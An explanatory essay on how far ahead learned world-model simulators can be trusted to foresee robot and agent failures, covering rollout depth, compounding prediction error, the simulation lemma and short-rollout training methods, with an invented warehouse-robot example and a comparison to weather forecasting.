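# How far ahead can a learned simulator be trusted to foresee an agent's failures?

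## What is a learned simulator, and what could it be trusted to foresee?

A learned simulator is a model, trained on recordings of some part of the world, that predicts what happens next from the current situation and an action. Researchers in robotics and reinforcement learning (the branch of machine learning in which a program improves by acting and receiving rewards) usually call it a world model. Developers of robots, self-driving cars and software agents increasingly test their systems inside such models, looking for failures before the systems act in the real world. The value of these tests depends on how far ahead the predictions stay accurate, because each prediction in a simulated run starts from the one before it.

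The term "world model" is used loosely. World Labs' *A Functional Taxonomy of World Models* (2026) notes that it covers both a video generator that draws impossible flames and a physics engine that computes real combustion. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), by a team at the Shanghai AI Laboratory, finds no consensus on what such a model should predict. For testing, the useful definition is the narrow one in *World Model for Robot Learning* (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2026). Given the present state $x_t$ and a list of $H$ actions, the model supplies a probability distribution over the next $H$ states, $p(x_{t+1:t+H} \mid x_t, a_{t:t+H-1})$. The state can be a camera image, a table of positions or a compressed code. The predicted future has to change with the actions in the way the real one would, for example when the robot turns left instead of right.

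### A robot that sometimes clips a shelf

Suppose a wheeled warehouse robot carries stacked bins along narrow aisles, and on about three turns in a hundred, the back corner of its load clips a shelf upright. (The example and its numbers are invented.) The company has a new version of the steering software and wants to know, before deploying it, whether the robot would clip shelves less often with it. The robot with its software is the agent, and the rule it uses to choose actions from what it observes is its policy. The company also has months of recordings, with ten camera images a second, each stored with the wheel command the robot was carrying out. Its engineers train a learned simulator on these recordings.

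A simulated run, or rollout, begins when the engineers give the simulator one real image of the robot entering a turn. The policy chooses a wheel command based on that image, and the simulator uses the image and the command to predict the next image, a tenth of a second later. The policy then chooses another command based on the predicted image, and the simulator predicts again from its own previous output. A turn takes twenty seconds, so the simulator makes two hundred predictions, and only the first starts from a real image. A person, or quite often another model, then labels the resulting video as clipped or clean.

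Jin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *WorldArena 2.0*, a benchmark for world models in robotics, write the heart of this loop as

$$a_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid h_t), \qquad \hat{o}_{t+1} \sim \hat{P}(\cdot \mid h_t, a_t).$$

Here $h_t$ is the history so far, $\pi$ the policy and $\hat{P}$ the simulator. The hat on $\hat{o}_{t+1}$ marks a predicted observation. Each round adds the action and the predicted observation to the history before the next round begins.

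In practice, the history a simulator predicts from is short. Wang, Syed and colleagues (2026), in *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation*, keep a window of recent frames and drop the oldest as new ones arrive, so the computation per step doesn't grow with the length of the run. Fairly soon, the window holds only frames the model generated. To prepare the model for the small errors in those frames, they add a little noise to the frames it predicts from during training.

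The rollout just described is a closed loop, because the policy reacts to the simulator's output. In an open loop, the simulator gets a fixed list of actions instead. Wang, Chou and colleagues demonstrate their model this way in *Hybrid Particle-Voxel Dynamics for Multimodal 3D World Simulation*, starting it from a few real frames and then giving it recorded actions. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) describes the same kind of test, in which the simulator gets only the first observation of a session and the actions the policy produced in that session.

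If the simulated warehouse floor is slightly too slippery, the robot slides wide. An open-loop simulation keeps applying the recorded commands anyway, whereas a policy in a closed loop would see the shelf getting closer and steer away. Open loop is the cleaner way to check the simulator, because someone can compare the predicted video with the real one. But it needs a list of actions, and a policy that has never driven the aisle hasn't produced one, so the company has to close the loop to learn what a new policy would do.

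### Why test in a simulator made from data?

For decades, engineers have simulated robots by entering the shapes, masses and friction of objects and computing how they move from the equations of motion. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Choromanski, Devin and colleagues, 2025) lists the difficulties of doing this for a robot meant to handle anything: somebody has to build a digital copy of every object, soft things and people are hard to simulate, and making the rendered scene look enough like the real camera image can take months of expert work. A simulator learned from recordings avoids most of that labour. For each of their real-world tasks, Wang, Syed and colleagues recorded about 600 episodes of a robot playing with the objects, which took one person roughly six hours.

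It is harder, however, to say when a learned simulator applies. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) notes that a physics simulator may come with explicit conditions under which it is valid, whereas a learned one depends on its data and on how well it generalises from them. An engineer can write down that a friction formula holds for dry concrete, but nobody can tell by inspecting a neural network that its training data never included a half-empty stack of bins swaying. The two kinds of simulator can also be combined. In OmniDreams, a driving system described in *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026), a learned model generates the sensor images while a conventional simulator handles traffic and physics.

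Cost is the everyday reason for testing in simulation at all. Each real trial needs somebody to put the objects back and set up the same starting conditions again. Choromanski and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, ran more than 1,600 real trials to validate their simulator on eight versions of a policy and five tasks. Danger is another reason. The same team wanted to know what a robot arm would do if told to grab a block quickly with a human hand nearby, which is a poor experiment to run first with a real hand. (In simulation the gripper touched the hand. The team then reproduced the behaviour with props.)

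A learned simulator can also test an agent in situations too rare to wait for. Waymo (2026), whose cars have driven nearly 200 million miles without a driver, uses one to put its driving software in front of a tornado or an elephant, and to replay a recorded drive with a different decision in it. The underlying model, Google DeepMind's Genie 3, learned from a very large and varied collection of videos, so it can draw on scenes that Waymo's own fleet never encountered. This is a reasonable but partial solution. As the Shanghai team observes, the failures that matter most for safety may never appear in a fixed set of training data. It is also hard to check whether a simulated elephant moves around a car as a real one would, because real encounters are so rare.

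### How deep is a rollout?

Rollout depth is the number of successive predictions that go back into the simulator. Measuring a rollout in seconds can mislead, because simulators differ in how much time a single prediction covers. Many robot policies choose a chunk of actions at once, and the simulator predicts the whole chunk in one prediction. For a run of $H$ steps with chunks of $K$ actions, Jin and colleagues give the greatest number of predictions as $\lceil H/K \rceil$, which is $H/K$ rounded up. The warehouse robot's turn has 200 steps, so its depth is 200 with one action at a time, 20 with chunks of ten, and 13 with chunks of sixteen. A run that ends early, for example because the robot has hit the shelf, needs fewer predictions.

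Two published set-ups show how much a comparison of rollout lengths depends on whether they are counted in seconds or predictions. Wang, Syed and colleagues compare their simulator with real recordings over 192 steps, or 19.2 seconds, predicting one frame at a time. Choromanski and colleagues run eight-second episodes with a policy that issues one-second chunks, each at 50 commands a second. If their video model generates one chunk per prediction, an episode takes eight predictions. The first rollout is then 2.4 times as long in seconds but 24 times as long in predictions. Chunking gives errors fewer chances to feed into later predictions, but each prediction has to cover more time, and the policy gets no new observation until the chunk ends. For a language-model agent, which acts by writing messages or calling software tools, the natural unit is the turn.

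A simulator can run for longer than its predictions can be believed. As Jin and colleagues warn, "a configured query budget is not an empirical stability horizon". The Interactive World Simulator of Wang, Syed and colleagues runs stably for more than ten minutes at 15 frames a second, some 9,000 frames, which is a real engineering achievement. But "stably" here means that the images stay coherent. The frame-by-frame comparison with reality covers 19.2 seconds, and most of the policy tests stop at 200 steps. A ten-minute simulated video of the warehouse could stay sharp throughout and still show a robot in the wrong aisle from the second minute on.

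### Five things a simulator might get right

A simulator can succeed at one kind of prediction and fail at a closely related one. The warehouse's operators might want it to predict the exact future state, such as where the load will be, to the centimetre, twelve seconds from now. They might want the failure rate, which here is three clips in a hundred turns, or only a ranking of two policies so that they can choose between them. An engineer repairing the fault would want to know the kind of failure and when it happens, for instance that the back left corner catches the upright just as the robot straightens. The safety manager would want assurance that the new policy does not clip shelves at all.

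Suppose the company records a hundred real turns, three of them with a clip, then simulates the same turns and gets three clips, but in three other turns. The simulated failure rate is exactly right, even though the simulator missed every real failure. Published figures show something similar. In *WorldLine* (2026), a model judging single runs from simulated videos was right 74% of the time with the best simulator tested. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* reports a correlation of 0.983 between simulated and real success rates for six policies, each averaged over 90 sessions. The tests differ too much for a direct comparison, but averaging over 90 sessions lets mistakes in opposite directions cancel, which can't happen with a verdict on one run.

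A simulator can rank policies correctly even when it gets their failure rates wrong. If the old policy clips a shelf on three turns in a hundred and the new one on one, a simulator that predicts six and two doubles both rates but still shows which policy to install. *Robotic Video World Models* (2026), a survey, defends simulated testing on these grounds: predicted success rates do not always match the real ones, but they help developers rank their policies. The Google DeepMind simulator underestimated robots' success, the Interactive World Simulator slightly overestimated it on three tasks out of four, and both teams found the comparisons between policies useful. This works as long as the error is about the same for every policy. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* warns that a simulator tuned on familiar policies may misrank one that visits new states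 or exploits a flaw in the simulation. For example, if the new steering software keeps close to the inside shelf, where no recorded robot ever drove, the simulator may rank it wrongly.

An overall measure of accuracy can miss the details that determine how and when an agent fails. Jin and colleagues tested models that predict what a robot's touch sensors will register. One of them, Genie Envisioner, beat another, Vidar, on a standard measure of similarity between predicted and true sensor images (0.456 against 0.278). But it was worse at predicting when contact begins and ends, and a robot relying on its predictions inserted a plug in none of ten attempts, against seven of ten with Vidar. This was one task and twenty attempts, so it proves little about the two models. It does show that a model can be more accurate overall and still be worse at timing contact, which it would need to predict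 to foresee a robot clipping a shelf.

The absence of failure is the hardest thing to establish with a simulator. Even if the simulator is flawless, a policy that clips an upright on one turn in a hundred will complete a hundred turns cleanly more than a third of the time. A flawed simulator may also produce a clean record because it cannot depict the failure. If its training recordings contain hardly any collisions, it may show the load passing an upright that a real load would hit. Wang, Zhang and colleagues caution that a finite test without collisions does not prove that the model represents every relevant hazard. They add that the value of simulated testing depends on whether the simulator is independent enough of the system it tests. A policy and a simulator that learned from the same recordings both lack training on any situation missing from those recordings.

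So the five can have different horizons, and they don't become unreliable in any fixed order. At step 60 the simulated load may be eight centimetres from where the real one would be, which is too far off for an exact forecast in a tight aisle. If such errors are towards the shelf about as often as away from it, the failure rate over a thousand runs may stay roughly right for much longer. If they are all away from the shelf, the rate is wrong early on, even while each image still looks nearly perfect.

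### A field that has run models on their own output for decades

Weather forecasters have long dealt with the same problem. Numerical weather prediction computes future weather from an estimate of present weather, because nobody can measure the whole atmosphere. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) produces this estimate by data assimilation, which uses new observations to correct errors in a short forecast made from the previous estimate (Isaksen, 2013, *Data assimilation at ECMWF*). ECMWF's *From space to forecast* puts the number of measurements in the millions.

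From that estimate the model computes the atmosphere a short time later, then repeats the process from its own result, for up to 15 days in the centre's medium-range forecasts. A forecast's lead time is the time between its starting point and the moment it predicts. Monday's forecast for Thursday has a lead time of three days, and the last image of the robot's turn has a lead time of twenty seconds. The centre's main model is based on physics, but according to ECMWF's *Modelling and Prediction*, a machine-learned model has run beside it since February 2025. The machine-learned model closely resembles a learned simulator, except that it doesn't take actions as input.

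The atmosphere is chaotic, so small differences at the start can grow into quite different weather several days later. The centre therefore runs an ensemble, which is a set of forecasts of the same case that can differ in their starting states or in the models that produce them. Its ensemble has 51 members (ECMWF, 2022). According to the centre's forecast user guide, each member starts from slightly altered data, and the variation among them gives an indication of how predictable the atmosphere is.

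The comparison with weather forecasting has limits. Most obviously, a forecast does not change the storm, whereas the robot uses its simulator's predictions to decide where to go. The comparison is still useful because both methods run a model on its own output, and especially because weather forecasts are routinely checked. Prates (2021), in *Monitoring the ECMWF forecast system*, lists evaluation as the last of the basic steps of weather prediction, with daily errors as its first item. Monday's forecast for Thursday can be checked against Thursday's observations without a specially planned test. To check a simulated turn in the warehouse, someone has to send the same robot with the same policy into the same turn for real. This takes time and occasionally damages a shelf, which the simulator was supposed to avoid.

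## How do small prediction errors grow as a rollout gets longer?

The warehouse engineers can easily measure how wrong their simulator is after one prediction. They start it from a recorded image, let it predict the next one, and compare that prediction with the image the camera took. But they need to know how wrong it may be after two hundred predictions, each made from the one before. Error that grows this way is called compounding error.

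How errors grow depends on whether the simulator has to predict a score, such as the robot's average performance over many turns, or a state, such as where the load is at step 150. The worst possible error in the score grows roughly with the square of the rollout's length until it reaches the maximum the score allows. Growth of the error in the state depends heavily on the physics. This error may stop growing after a few dozen steps, or it may double every seven steps.

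### Error in the score

In reinforcement learning, an agent receives a reward at each step, and its return is the sum of those rewards over a run. Suppose the warehouse robot earns one point for each tenth of a second that it stays on its route and keeps its load clear of the shelves. A perfect 20-second turn then has a return of 200. The expected return is the average return over all the ways a turn might go.

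The reward error, $\epsilon_r$, is the largest difference between the simulator's predicted reward and the real reward in any state. The transition error, $\epsilon_p$, is the largest total variation between the predicted and real distributions of the next state. The total variation between two distributions is the largest gap between the probabilities they give to the same event. If a load in a certain position has a 3% chance of touching the upright in the next step, but the simulator predicts 2%, the total variation is at least 0.01. It is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they share no possible outcomes.

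Number the steps of a run from 0 to $H-1$. Let $V_h$ be the expected reward from step $h$ to the end, and $\hat{V}_h$ the simulator's figure for the same thing. The simulator may misjudge the reward at this step, it may send the robot to the wrong next state, and its figures for the later steps may already be off. Together these give

$$|V_h - \hat{V}_h| \le \epsilon_r + \epsilon_p\,(H-h-1) + \max|V_{h+1} - \hat{V}_{h+1}|.$$

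The middle term comes from the points still to be won. After step $h$ there are at most $H-h-1$ of them, so moving a probability of $\epsilon_p$ from the best possible next state to the worst changes the expected return by at most $\epsilon_p(H-h-1)$. Adding up from the last step back to the first gives the simulation lemma:

$$|V_0 - \hat{V}_0| \le H\epsilon_r + \tfrac{1}{2}H(H-1)\,\epsilon_p.$$

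Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, prove it in this form, except that their measure of transition error is twice the total variation. They trace the original lemma to 2002 work by Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh on how an agent should explore.

The square appears because an error in predicting the state can affect every later reward. The number of later rewards at risk falls from 199 for an error at the first step to zero for one at the last, so the average is about half the run. A misjudged reward affects only its own step, so $\epsilon_r$ is multiplied by $H$ alone. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives the quadratic growth as the reason some researchers use only short rollouts, of fewer than about ten steps.

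Suppose the simulator predicts rewards perfectly and has a transition error of 0.001, which would be very good. Over 10 steps, its estimate of the expected return is wrong by at most 0.045 points out of a possible 10. The limit rises to 4.95 points out of 100 over 100 steps, and to 499.5 out of 1,000, about half the highest possible return, over 1,000 steps. Beyond about 2,000 steps, the limit exceeds the highest possible return, so it is no longer informative.

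Lobel and Parr show that the lemma overcounts. It lets the simulator misplace another $\epsilon_p$ of probability at every step, even when most of the probability is already in the wrong place. They track the overlap between the real and the simulated distribution of states instead. At each step at least a fraction $1-\epsilon_p$ of the overlap survives, so after $t$ steps at least $(1-\epsilon_p)^t$ remains. With perfect rewards, the limit on the error in the return becomes

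$$H - \frac{1-(1-\epsilon_p)^H}{\epsilon_p}.$$

| Steps (and highest possible return) | Simulation lemma | Lobel and Parr's limit |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.045 | 0.045 |
| 100 | 4.95 | 4.79 |
| 200 (one warehouse turn) | 19.9 | 18.6 |
| 1,000 | 499.5 | 367.7 |

The improvement is negligible for short rollouts and substantial for long ones. The same overlap argument limits the error in a simulated failure probability, which matters for safety claims. Nobody can improve the formula further using $\epsilon_p$ alone, because Lobel and Parr construct a case where the error exactly equals the value it gives. In a warehouse version of that case, the real robot always completes its route, but the simulated robot has a one-in-a-thousand chance at each step of getting stuck for good. After 1,000 steps, 63% of the simulated robots are stuck and none of the real ones are. *Theoretical Foundations and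 Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) concludes from this result that further gains have to come from training simulators differently, not from sharper analysis.

Most simulators do better than the limit, partly because many of their mistakes don't affect the score. *Model-based RL as a Minimalist Approach to Horizon-Free and Second-Order Bounds* (2024) gives a version of the lemma that counts, at each step, only the difference in expected future reward between the real next state and the simulated one. A wall simulated in the wrong colour then adds no error unless it changes what the robot does. The version in *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) replaces the worst transition error with an average over the states and actions that occur when the policy runs in the simulator. A simulator that is very inaccurate in the loading bay can therefore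 still have a low average error for turns in the aisles.

But that average has to be over the states the tested policy visits, and the engineers' recordings come from the old policy. The 2022 survey gives a second simulation lemma for this case, which adds a term for how far the tested policy departs from the policy that collected the data.

Total variation has the drawback, for simulators of physical things, that it ignores how far apart two positions are. If the load will certainly be at one point and the simulator puts it, with equal certainty, a millimetre to the left, the two distributions don't overlap and the total variation is 1. It would also be 1 if the simulator had put the load in another building. The engineers need a measure that takes distance into account.

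### Error in the state

Suppose the simulator's prediction is at most $\epsilon$ away from the truth after one step from a correct starting point. The second step then starts from a slightly wrong state. The first error grows or shrinks depending on the dynamics, the rules by which one state leads to the next. Let $L$ be the largest factor by which the dynamics can multiply the difference between two states in one step, given the same action. If $L$ is 1.1, two loads that are 1 mm apart will be at most 1.1 mm apart one step later.

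At every step the old error is multiplied by at most $L$, and the simulator adds a new error of at most $\epsilon$. After $H$ steps the total is therefore at most

$$\epsilon\,(1 + L + L^2 + \dots + L^{H-1}) = \epsilon\,\frac{L^H-1}{L-1},$$

or simply $H\epsilon$ when $L$ is exactly 1. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a rougher form of this, proportional to $\epsilon L^H/(L-1)$, and credits it to a 2018 paper by Kavosh Asadi, Dipendra Misra and Michael Littman. With a one-step error of 1 mm, the limits are:

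| Steps | $L=0.9$ | $L=1$ | $L=1.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.5 mm | 10 mm | 16 mm |
| 50 | 10 mm | 50 mm | 1.16 m |
| 200 | 10 mm | 200 mm | 1,900 km |

When $L$ is below 1, the dynamics shrink differences, and old errors fade about as fast as new ones arrive. Examples are a ball rolling to the bottom of a bowl and an arm whose motors keep pulling it back to a commanded position. When $L$ is 1, old errors stay the same size and new ones add to them. When $L$ is above 1, old errors grow with each step, as with a broom balanced on its end or a stack of bins about to topple.

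The value of a better simulator also depends on $L$. If engineers halve the one-step error at $L=1$, they can simulate twice as far before reaching the same total error. At $L=1.1$, each halving adds about seven steps. So for a system that amplifies errors, no realistic improvement in one-step accuracy makes long rollouts accurate in this sense.

### Why the real error is usually smaller

The 1,900 km in the table could not occur in practice, because the load would hit a shelf long before that. Both formulas describe the worst case, in which every error is as large as possible and points in the most damaging direction.

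Errors in random directions partly cancel. With $L=1$ and independent errors of about 1 mm per step, the typical total after 50 steps is about 7 mm (the square root of 50), compared with a worst case of 50 mm. After 200 steps, it is about 14 mm, compared with a worst case of 200 mm. But systematic errors don't cancel. If the simulated floor is a little too slippery, every prediction puts the load slightly too far out, and the total error comes close to the worst case.

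Errors also saturate, meaning that they stop growing, because the environment limits how large they can get. A robot in an aisle, for example, can't be further from its predicted position than the aisle is long. Once the simulated robot's movements are unrelated to the real one's, the distance between them fluctuates around a typical value, so the error curve is flat even though the forecast is useless.

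$L$ itself can also overstate the growth, because it describes the worst single step. *Statistical Efficiency of Single- and Multi-step Models for Forecasting and Control* (Somalwar, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses a two-variable system in which every disturbance eventually dies away, but a single step can stretch a difference by a factor of 1.53. Applied ten times, that factor would allow 70-fold growth. Over ten steps, the difference can actually grow at most 3.9-fold, and after that it shrinks.

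Lambert, Pister and Calandra (2022, *Investigating Compounding Prediction Errors in Learned Dynamics Models*) tested what makes prediction errors grow in practice. They built a simple artificial system with three state variables and an adjustable eigenvalue, the number that determines how fast a disturbance grows or fades in the long run. For each setting, they trained neural networks to predict one step ahead, fed their predictions back in as input, and compared the results with the system's true trajectory.

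When the eigenvalue was well below 1, the error soon levelled off instead of compounding. As the eigenvalue approached 1, accuracy fell quickly, and above 1 the errors grew too fast to plot sensibly. The other factors tested mattered less. More random noise made the best predictions worse but did not make the errors grow faster. Going from 3 state variables to as many as 81 had little effect on the growth, provided the dynamics stayed about equally stable. The type of network made some difference, but the best type on one simulated robot was not the best on another.

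This helps some simulators and hurts others, mostly regardless of how well they were built. But Lambert and colleagues note that in most cases the error levels off only when the predictions are already useless for control. On their artificial system, predicting zero at every step gave about the same error as the neural network. So a flat error curve doesn't show that a simulator still works that far into a rollout. Checking that requires comparing the simulator with a forecast made without one, as weather forecasters routinely do.

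The team also used recordings from real machines, including a 27-gram quadrotor flown at two control frequencies. Over the same number of steps, predictions were more accurate at the lower frequency, even though each step covered more time. Fewer, longer predictions can work better, as with the chunked robot policies described earlier.

### Short rollouts from real starting points

The best-known response to compounding error is to avoid long rollouts. Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *When to Trust Your Model*, wanted to use a learned simulator to train a policy with less real experience, and began by asking when this is guaranteed to work. Their tasks weigh a reward $t$ steps ahead by $\gamma^t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is slightly below 1. The sum $T = 1+\gamma+\gamma^2+\dots$, which equals $1/(1-\gamma)$, plays the part of the run's length. It is 100 when $\gamma$ is 0.99.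 For rewards of at most 1, the guarantee they proved for the real return $\eta$, given the simulated return $\hat{\eta}$, simplifies to

$$\eta \ge \hat{\eta} - \left[\,2T(T-1)\,\epsilon_m + 4T^2\epsilon_\pi\right].$$

Here $\epsilon_m$ is the simulator's transition error on the states visited by the policy that collected the data, and $\epsilon_\pi$ is how much the new policy's choices differ from that policy's, again in total variation. If training raises the simulated return by more than the bracketed term, the real return must also rise.

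The guarantee is very hard to use. With $T=100$ and a transition error of 0.001, the bracket is about 20 out of a possible 100 if the new policy makes exactly the same choices as the old one. If its choices differ by 0.01, the bracket is about 420, which is above the maximum, so the guarantee rules nothing out. This happens because the proof assumes nothing about how accurate the simulator is in unfamiliar states, so it has to allow for the worst case.

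Janner and colleagues then changed the procedure. Their method, model-based policy optimization, stores states that the agent has visited in the real environment. It picks states from this store, runs the current policy in the simulator for only $k$ steps from each, and trains the policy on the results. Because these branched rollouts start from states throughout the task, the task can be a thousand steps long while no rollout is longer than $k$ steps. In the corresponding guarantee, the simulator's error is multiplied by $k$ rather than by a second factor of about $T$.

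Taken literally, even this guarantee is best at $k=0$, which means not using the simulator at all. So the team measured how quickly a simulator's error rises in practice as the policy moves away from the one that supplied the data. The error rose more slowly when the simulator had trained on more data, and when the measured error used in the formula was low enough, the best $k$ was above zero. This is a reasonable argument for short rollouts, but the guarantee now depends on a measurement of how well the simulator generalises, which could be different for another robot.

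The experiments used standard simulated robots, so the learned simulator had to imitate a physics engine, not the physical world. On the Hopper, a one-legged robot, the best schedule lengthened the rollouts from 1 step to 15 as training went on, and no task used more than 25. Single-step rollouts kept much of the benefit. At 200 steps the simulator was still accurate enough to use, but the policy learned less well than with shorter rollouts. At 500 steps the simulator was too inaccurate for effective learning. On the Ant, a four-legged robot, the method did as well after 300,000 steps in the physics engine as a leading method without a learned simulator did after 3 million.

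In one of their checks, the two kinds of error behaved differently. They recorded a 450-step sequence of hops and replayed its actions in the learned simulator 1,000 times. The predictions spread out and the regular hopping motion gradually blurred. Yet when they ran a trained policy in both the simulator and the physics engine, its returns in the two were highly correlated. The check covered only one robot, and the policy was trained on short rollouts, which gave it little chance to exploit the simulator's mistakes. An engineer could have used that simulator to estimate the total score at rollout lengths where it could no longer predict the position of the foot.

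### Training the simulator on longer predictions

A simulator trained on single steps always receives real states as input during training, but in a rollout it receives its own predictions. Talvitie (2014, 2016) trained models on their own outputs so that they would learn to correct their earlier errors. *Combating the Compounding-Error Problem with a Multi-step Model* (Asadi, Kim and colleagues, 2019) avoids feeding predictions back by using a model that takes a whole sequence of actions and directly predicts the resulting state.

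Neither method always helps. Somalwar and colleagues, extending a 2025 conference paper, worked out when each one helps in linear systems, where the next state is a weighted sum of the current state and action, plus noise. They compared a one-step model trained on single steps, a one-step model trained on the error of its whole rollout, and a direct predictor with separate parameters for every step ahead.

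If the model sees the full state, all three methods approach the right answer as data accumulate, but one-step training needs the least data and direct prediction needs the most. The direct predictor has to learn to predict each number of steps ahead separately, while the one-step model learns a single rule and applies it repeatedly. Training on rollouts falls in between because the error that the model learns from includes the accumulated noise of several steps.

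If the model sees only part of the state, the order reverses. The direct predictor has the smallest lasting error, the one-step model has the largest, and training on rollouts again falls in between. The one-step model learns a wrong rule that more data won't correct. In the two-variable system above, disturbances eventually fade by a tenth per step. When the model saw only one of the two variables, through a noisy sensor, it learned a rule that made them fade by a hundredth per step. The resulting error is small after one step but large after fifty. Somalwar and colleagues found the same two orderings in a small nonlinear example, at horizons from 5 to 25 steps.

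They also used the predictors to choose actions. In one partly observed example with a planning horizon of 20 steps, only the controller based on the direct predictor kept the system stable. In a fully observed example, the direct predictor gave better control than the rollout-trained model even though its predictions were worse. More accurate predictions therefore don't always lead to better decisions, even in a system this simple.

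Most learned robot simulators work from partial observations. A single camera image of the warehouse robot doesn't show how heavy the load is or how fast it is swaying. A window of recent frames shows the speed but not the weight. Rollout training should therefore help, and it often does. In a replication on a four-legged robot, discussed later with the evidence on ensembles, it cut the error 5.9-fold at 368 steps. These methods reduce the errors the simulator adds at each step, but they can't make a toppling stack of bins less sensitive to its starting position.

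### Letting the depth vary

A simulator may be excellent in open aisles but poor wherever objects touch, so a fixed rollout depth is too short in the aisles and too long near contact. Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, let the depth depend on the state. They treat the simulator's error at each step as if it were a reward, so the total error over the next $h$ steps becomes a kind of return. An agent can learn to predict this return from recorded experience, just as it learns to predict ordinary returns.

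Their illustration is a maze of four rooms with a simulator that is perfect in three of them and entirely wrong in the fourth. A method with a fixed rollout depth failed to learn at all. The adaptive method learned to look far ahead in the three rooms where the simulator was accurate and hardly at all in the fourth. It also beat a method that used no simulator.

This approach finds where a simulator is inaccurate, which would be useful in testing as well as training. It doesn't show how many steps a rollout should run. The formula connecting the learned error to the error in the return contains a constant that depends on how sharply future reward changes from one state to the next, and nobody knows its value in practice. Xiao and colleagues therefore set no cut-off and give deeper predictions less weight where the error is larger. The method also needs real transitions from a region, so it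 can't reliably warn about places the robot has never been. Other methods stop a rollout when several models begin to disagree, but whether disagreement tracks error is a separate question.

### When longer rollouts help

*Double Horizon Model-Based Policy Optimization* (Kubo, Parmas and Ishii, 2025) uses rollouts of two lengths because rollouts do two jobs in training. The first is to carry the agent from old recorded states to the states its current policy would reach. Longer rollouts do this better until the simulator's errors take over. The second is to show how a small change in the policy would change the return. That calculation runs backwards through every simulated step and becomes very noisy over long rollouts, even if the simulator is accurate. The method therefore uses a 20-step rollout for the first job, then a 5-step rollout from the states it reaches for the second. On one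 set of standard tasks, it needed about as little real experience as a leading competitor and a sixteenth of the computing time.

*Efficient VLA Reinforcement Learning via Subchunk Rollouts in Latent World Models* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, November 2026) tests rollouts of up to 50 steps. The team starts with a large policy that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot actions. They leave it unchanged and train a small second policy to correct its actions. The large policy proposes 50 actions at once, which the team divides into subchunks of five. For each subchunk, the small policy adjusts the five actions and the simulator makes one prediction of their outcome, as a compressed code rather than an image. The team compared rollouts of 10, 25 and 50 steps, and the 50-step rollouts trained the best policy.

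These 50-step rollouts take only ten predictions, because each prediction covers five steps. That is fewer than the 15 predictions that worked best on the Hopper in 2019, though the robots and simulators are too different for a strict comparison. Part of the progress comes from making each prediction cover more time.

The simulator is also trained on its own output, and it has to get every position in its window of recent predictions right, as well as the last one. To test this, Tang and colleagues replayed ten recorded runs over 100 steps, or 20 predictions. They compared the decoded images with the true ones using the peak signal-to-noise ratio, a measure in decibels that rises as two images become more alike. They then trained a policy in each simulator and tested it on a set of long tasks.

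| Training of the simulator | Image match at step 100 | Success of the resulting policy |
|---|---|---|
| Single steps only | 15.5 dB | 61.4% |
| On its own output, scoring only the last position | 23.8 dB | 68.0% |
| On its own output, scoring every position | 25.2 dB | 71.2% |

The gap between the first and last rows corresponds to a roughly ninefold reduction in the images' squared error. The effect on the policy is smaller than it looks, because a small policy that only imitated expert demonstrations, without any simulated rollouts, already succeeded on 68.0% of these tasks, compared with 52.0% for the large policy alone.

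### Why a good depth for training may be too shallow for a test

Suppose the new steering policy takes a corner slightly wide at step 30. This sets the load swaying, and at step 170 the load swings into an upright. To foresee the collision, a simulated test has to predict the sway correctly over 140 steps. If the dynamics amplify errors by only 2% per step, a 1 mm error at step 30 grows to 16 mm by step 170, not counting the errors added along the way.

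Training never requires a simulator to do this. A 15-step branch covers either the wide corner or the collision, and the agent connects them through its learned estimate of future reward. Tang and colleagues use the same method, starting rollouts near the end of the task, where success is within reach, and moving the starting points earlier as training proceeds. But the branches start from states the robot has visited, so if no robot has yet entered a corner in the new way, the store contains no states with a swaying load to start from.

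Training also tolerates more error than a safety test does. A policy improves if the simulator is right about which actions are better on average, and if the simulator is wrong, the next batch of real experience can correct it. Janner and colleagues retrained their simulator on fresh data throughout. Tang and colleagues added ten new runs in the task environment after each round of training, and measured success rates there rather than in the learned simulator. A safety test gets no such correction if the company acts on its result, and that result may depend on an event that happens once in a hundred turns. By the simulation lemma, with a transition error of 0.001, the return of a 15-step rollout is wrong by at most 0.1 points. For the full turn of 200 steps, the limit is 19.9 points.

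A short training depth also doesn't prove that a simulator fails beyond it. The Hopper simulator was accurate enough at 200 steps, but shorter rollouts trained better policies. Kubo and colleagues chose 5 steps to keep a calculation stable. The warehouse engineers have to measure their own simulator's error out to step 200 to set the depth of their test, because they can't rely on a number like 15 or 50 from this literature. They have to measure that error for the quantity they plan to report, on turns driven by the policy they plan to install.

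## How do weather forecasters decide how far ahead a forecast is useful?

Weather forecasters consider a forecast useful as long as it beats a simple guess based on past weather. The lead time at which it stops beating that guess is called the skill horizon. For the weather at one place and one moment, that horizon is now about two to three weeks. It differs between temperature and wind, between the hemispheres, and between a single moment and a weekly average.

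### Where the two-week limit came from

In 1963 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz published a system of three equations with no randomness. Two almost identical starting states in this system can lead to unrelated outcomes. Small errors grow exponentially, as they do in the toppling stack of bins, so each halving of the starting error extends the forecast by the same amount of time.

How far ahead a forecast is useful depends on how fast its errors double. *The Forecast Skill Horizon* (Buizza and Leutbecher, 2015) lists estimates of the doubling time for the atmosphere: 5 days in a 1966 report by Jule Charney and colleagues, 3 days in 1969, about 2 days in a 1982 study by Lorenz, and as little as 1.5 days in 2002. Given the size of the errors in the starting state in the 1960s, the first two estimates implied that forecasts would become useless after about two weeks. Reducing those starting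 errors could extend that limit. With a doubling time of 3 days, cutting them to an eighth would add nine days.

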